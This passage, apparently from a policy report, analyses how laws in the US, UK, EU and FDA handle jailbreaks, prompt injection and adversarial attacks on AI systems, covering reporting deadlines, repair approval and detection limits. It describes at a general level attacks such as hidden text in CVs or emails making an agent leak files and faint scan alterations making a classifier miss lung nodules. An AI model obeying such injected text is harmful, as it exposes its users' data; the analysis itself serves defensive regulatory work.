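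A safeguard bypass was therefore at issue, although this explanation comes mainly from Anthropic, which had to withdraw its products. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass but shared the same underlying model. Some US organisations regained access to it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This sequence suggests that the new classifier helped to end the restrictions, but it does not show that the original safeguards were weak enough to justify them.

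Export controls are a poor tool for managing jailbreaks. They restrict who may receive a technology, so they set no standard for how severe a jailbreak must be or what repair is good enough. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement about jailbreaks in every other safeguard makes the warning plausible. But officials who fear that a jailbreak could enable serious cyberattacks may have to decide before testing is complete.

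Neither California nor New York would require a report of the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal, because it caused no harm. Yet telling the federal government about it led to a 19-day loss of service for Anthropic's customers. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing until they have fixed a flaw. A published severity threshold, with time to fix less serious flaws, would make early reporting less risky for them.

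In response, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards so that officials can test them, and take part in the clearing house. It also planned to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. These promises cover harmless jailbreaks, which the state laws leave out, but they bind only Anthropic, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

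### The UK's code and the ETSI standard

The UK's most detailed guidance is the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published by the government in January 2025. The Code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Organisations that choose to follow it must meet the provisions marked "shall", while those marked "should" are recommendations. It divides most of the work between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who run it on their own infrastructure.

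| Task | Who does it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Log what the system and its users do | System operators | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | System operators | Should |
| Monitor the system's internal states where this helps security | Both | Should |
| Watch for changes in performance that could affect security | Both | Should |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Both | Shall |
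| Prepare and test a plan for managing incidents | Both | Shall |
| Provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them | Developers | Shall |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developers | Should |

The Code is more specific about attacks than the EU's Article 72, and it covers much the same steps a security team takes, from logging to reporting to repair. It is weakest on detection, because operators must keep logs but are only advised to read them. An operator could therefore comply without noticing a prompt injection recorded in its own logs. The provision on internal states is unusually forward-looking, since it would cover the probes that Google and Reflection AI use, but few deployers could follow it because a company that uses a model through an API cannot see the model's activations.

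The advice to retest after a major update resembles the EU's rule on substantial modifications, but no authority has to approve the result. A provider under attack can release a filter rule immediately and run the full tests afterwards, though nobody outside the company checks whether it does.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the Code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the Code's 13 principles, and companies in different countries can use the same text in their contracts. An employer could, for example, make its provisions binding on the recruitment assistant's provider by including them in their contract. The standard is not harmonised under the EU's AI Act, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 15, though it may help the provider show that its security is appropriate.

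### The AI Security Institute and the prospect of a law

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and works mainly by testing. Its staff have attacked the safeguards of several leading models, often before release, and told the developers what they found. They also keep testing models after release, as they did with Fable 5. The institute is therefore one of the few public bodies that can confirm a new technique itself instead of relying on a company's account.

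The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a repair or impose a fine, and developers have no legal duty to report jailbreaks to it. Companies have cooperated partly because they get skilled testing that they would otherwise have to pay for. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, and the institute would then have only the access that any customer has.

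In the United Kingdom, existing regulators handle enforcement, each within its own field. The Information Commissioner can act if a prompt injection exposes personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority can act if a bank's AI system harms customers. This lets people who know an industry judge the harm, but if the same technique works on a bank's assistant and a hospital's, two regulators may treat the attacks as unrelated cases.

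In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated AI bill and was putting international agreement first. A British developer that discovers a universal jailbreak therefore does not have to tell anyone unless the jailbreak leads to a harm that another law covers, though it can choose to warn the institute, its competitors and the public.

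## Monitoring duties in product-security and medical-device law

Some AI systems also fall under older laws on software and medical devices. These laws require manufacturers to deal with weaknesses found after a product goes on sale. The EU's product-security law emphasizes quick reports and repairs, while American medical-device law puts more weight on showing that a change is safe before it reaches patients.

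### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty covers products already on sale before 11 December 2027.

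Whether the CRA applies to an AI product depends largely on where its software runs. The Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app people install on a phone is a product under the CRA, but one they reach only through a web browser normally is not. A chatbot offered in both forms can therefore be covered only as an installed app. The CRA also covers any remote processing that a covered app needs and that its manufacturer designed, which would include the manufacturer's own model.

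A company that builds someone else's model into its product and sells it under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, according to CMS's *AI in every product*. The CRA does not cover cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so it may not cover the rented model. It would not normally cover the recruitment assistant as a web subscription, but it would cover a version installed on recruiters' laptops. Medical devices are exempt from the CRA because the EU has separate rules for them.

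### Handling vulnerabilities after sale

From December 2027, the CRA will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. They must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", provide security updates free of charge in most cases, and publish a description of each vulnerability once a fix is available. They also need a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined had no public channel for reporting flaws, and the CRA will make that unlawful for the products it covers.

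The CRA also requires regular security tests. The Commission's guidance says that manufacturers must check whether new threats require new tests, not just repeat the same ones (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). This is good advice for AI products because their attackers adapt quickly.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and share any fix it has developed. Suppose the recruitment company bundles another developer's model with its laptop software and finds that the model obeys hidden text in CVs. It would have to tell the developer, unless it could confirm that the developer already knew. Article 73 of the AI Act contains no such duty. The company would have to warn only the developer, though, so other companies that use the model might not learn of the vulnerability until somebody published it.

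Supporting a product for five years can be difficult when it is built on a model that its developer may retire much sooner. The CRA makes this easier by letting a software manufacturer fix only the latest version, provided users of older versions can move to it at no extra cost.

### Whether a jailbreak or prompt injection is a vulnerability

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits this definition well when it lets an outsider steal data or misuse a tool. The product is susceptible because it treats untrusted text as a command, and the attacker exploits this against the product's owner. CMS likewise treats prompt injection as a security risk when a company connects a model to documents, emails or web pages. EchoLeak received a CVE entry for much the same reason.

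Jailbreaks are harder to classify. An employee who jailbreaks a company's assistant to read colleagues' private files has breached the confidentiality of data, as an ordinary hacker would. A user who gets a chatbot on their own laptop to explain how to make a weapon has not broken into anything. The result may be far more dangerous, but the CRA concerns product security, and its recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people.

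| Event | Is it a vulnerability? | Must the manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's email makes an installed assistant send out private files | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher demonstrates the same attack, and nobody else has used it | Yes | No |
| An employee jailbreaks an installed assistant to read colleagues' files | Probably | Probably |
| A user jailbreaks an installed chatbot to get forbidden instructions | Doubtful | Probably not |
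| A criminal attacks a chatbot that runs only on a website | Outside the CRA | No |

These are interpretations of the text, and no court has ruled on them. The researcher's case is the clearest, because the recitals exempt vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. Manufacturers may still report them voluntarily.

Under this definition, the requirement that products go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities could, if read literally, keep nearly all agents that read outside text off the market. Prompt injection succeeded at least once against every agent in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. But the requirement applies "on the basis of" the manufacturer's risk assessment, and Orrick explains that some risk may remain if the manufacturer has addressed it sufficiently. A workable reading would treat a specific attack that reliably works as a known vulnerability,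 and the general susceptibility of language models as a risk to limit, for instance by restricting an agent's tools.

### Reporting within 24 hours

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. There are three steps:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
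2. A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, describing the product, the general nature of the attack and any measures taken.
3. A final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a manufacturer's updates. The final report on an incident is due a month after the second notification. An attacker who poisoned the data used to retrain a product's detector might well cause such an incident.

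It is debatable when the 24-hour period for an early warning starts. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer's complaint or a news story can start it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission's test is whether an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. Suppose a customer complains at 9 a.m. on Monday that an email assistant has leaked files, and the manufacturer confirms an attack at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Under the Commission's test, the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday. If the complaint alone started the period, the warning would have been due at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, six hours before the manufacturer confirmed the attack. The Commission's test makes more sense for AI because a strange answer is often just a mistake, but a manufacturer that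 leaves complaints unread for a week is unlikely to be treated leniently.

If the manufacturer releases a filter rule on Thursday, this mitigating measure appears to start the 14-day period for submitting the final report. The retrained detector may not be ready before that deadline, so the report might describe only the filter rule. The CRA also does not require information on how well the fix resists reworded attacks.

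The report goes to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, the national team passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The team can delay this in exceptional cases, for example if a fix is expected soon and sharing the details would be risky. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. CMS puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

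The CRA can therefore require a report of a prompt injection in an installed product much sooner than the AI Act. The duty applies once there is evidence of exploitation, even if no death, discrimination or other serious harm has occurred. It does not speed up reports of dangerous techniques that nobody has yet used.

The manufacturer usually needs no approval for the repair. A security update counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, only if it changes the product's purpose or adds risks that the original assessment did not foresee. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters data flows. Retraining a detector on the user's laptop would probably not count, but replacing it with one that sends every email to a remote server might. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification, but it is discussing companies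 that adapt an existing product. Applying that view to every security retraining would discourage the repairs the CRA is meant to speed up.

### Article 42(3) of the AI Act

A high-risk AI system on a laptop may have to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the CRA and the AI Act. Article 42(3), which the Digital Omnibus added in July, prevents some of the duplication. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system within the CRA's scope counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA:

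- The product meets the CRA's security requirements.
- The manufacturer's process for handling vulnerabilities meets them too.
- The declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the last condition, a manufacturer that secures its passwords and updates but ignores attacks on the model cannot claim to comply with Article 15. Under the CRA's recitals, the risk assessment for such a system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Article 12(1) of the CRA already had the same effect before the Omnibus, so Article 42(3) mainly helps people reading the AI Act find the rule there.

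The CRA may also help with agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15 of the AI Act, which includes data poisoning and evasion, suits agents poorly. The CRA's requirements are more general. Where relevant, products must limit the routes open to attackers, reduce the damage an attack can do and record important internal activity. These measures are useful against prompt injection even when nobody can prevent the model from following a hidden instruction.

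Article 42(3) does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. Cybersecurity can be difficult to separate from robustness, since *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. For example, a classifier's failure on a deliberately altered image is a cybersecurity problem and its failure on a blurred image is a robustness problem, but the same retraining might fix both. Article 42(3) also does not help with the web version of the recruitment assistant or with medical devices, because the CRA does not apply to them.

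### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, medical-device manufacturers apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to these applications since 29 March 2023, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Much AI diagnostic software would qualify.

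According to an FDA presentation on the law, the applicant must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities and exploits after sale "in a reasonable time". The plan must include procedures for coordinated disclosure. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity updates* reports that since October 2023 the agency has refused to accept applications that lack the required content. The FDA can therefore demand a monitoring plan when the manufacturer most wants its cooperation. However, a device already on sale needs no such plan until its manufacturer applies again.

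A plan written for conventional software may overlook attacks on the model. Hospital security staff will look for stolen passwords and outdated components, but an attacker may need neither to alter a scan so that a classifier misreads it. For an AI device, the plan should also specify who checks unexplained errors for signs of manipulation and how long the hospital keeps the original images.

### Approving changes in advance

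Manufacturers normally need to submit another application to make significant changes to an approved device. For AI devices, the FDA lets them include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A PCCP must include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Jha, *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*).

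Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for lung nodules in CT scans and finds 95% of them. A researcher discovers that an alteration too faint for radiologists to see makes the software miss most nodules. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could use this to hide a patient's illness. The manufacturer retrains the software on altered scans.

Its PCCP allows retraining to resist manipulated images, as long as the device keeps the same purpose and type of input. Each new version must find at least 95% of nodules in ordinary scans, raise no more false alarms than before, and find at least 90% in altered scans. The new version finds 95.2% and 91%, with no extra false alarms, so the manufacturer can document the results and release it. The plan had to describe the kind of repair and the tests, but it did not have to predict this particular alteration. The FDA might still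 reject a plan that described the repair and tests too vaguely.

If the retrained version finds 91% of nodules in altered scans but only 93% in ordinary ones, it fails a test in the plan, so the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. This limit protects patients. Suppose one scan in every thousand has been altered and the old version found 40% of the nodules in altered scans. Among 1,000 patients with nodules, the retrained version would catch about half a case more in altered scans but miss about 20 more in ordinary ones.

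The manufacturer might instead find that the classifier resists the attack only if it compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones. The plan does not cover this new type of input, so the change would probably need its own FDA review. Hospitals would keep using the vulnerable version during the review, but they could restrict who may edit stored scans and have radiologists read scans without relying on the software. The manufacturer may also be able to add a check outside the classifier that rejects altered files. Jha notes that PCCPs are only for changes that would otherwise need a new application, and many smaller repairs do not need one.

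| | Cyber Resilience Act | US medical-device rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a repair | Any vulnerability that poses a risk | Vulnerabilities and exploits found under the monitoring plan |
| What triggers a report | Evidence that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability, or a severe incident | Depends on the harm and the repair |
| Time allowed for a repair | "Without delay" | "A reasonable time" |
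| Who checks an ordinary repair | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if the change needs no application or falls within the PCCP |
| Who checks a major change | The manufacturer or an outside body, depending on the product | The FDA |

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the better model for spreading warnings, and the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for retraining. A chatbot's developer could similarly agree limits on later changes in advance, much as the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems plan changes in their first conformity assessment. Copying the FDA's review for chatbots in general would be a mistake, because new jailbreaks appear too often for an agency to approve each unplanned fix.

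### Whether the reports reveal attacks

The CRA's reporting system has been running for less than three months, so it is too early to judge. Under the CRA's recitals, ENISA should prepare a report on trends only every two years, for a cooperation group set up under another EU cybersecurity law. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform also opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Until ENISA adds one, the platform's data cannot show how many manufacturers meet the 24-hour deadline.

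Reports about medical AI have a more basic limitation, because a successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose hospitals use the lung software on 10,000 patients with nodules each year. At 95% accuracy, it will miss about 500 of them without any attack, and that number will typically vary by about 20 in either direction by chance. Ten successful attacks would be too few to notice, even if doctors reported every missed nodule. To find them, somebody would have to compare the scans the software read with the originals from the scanner, which is possible only if the hospital has kept both.
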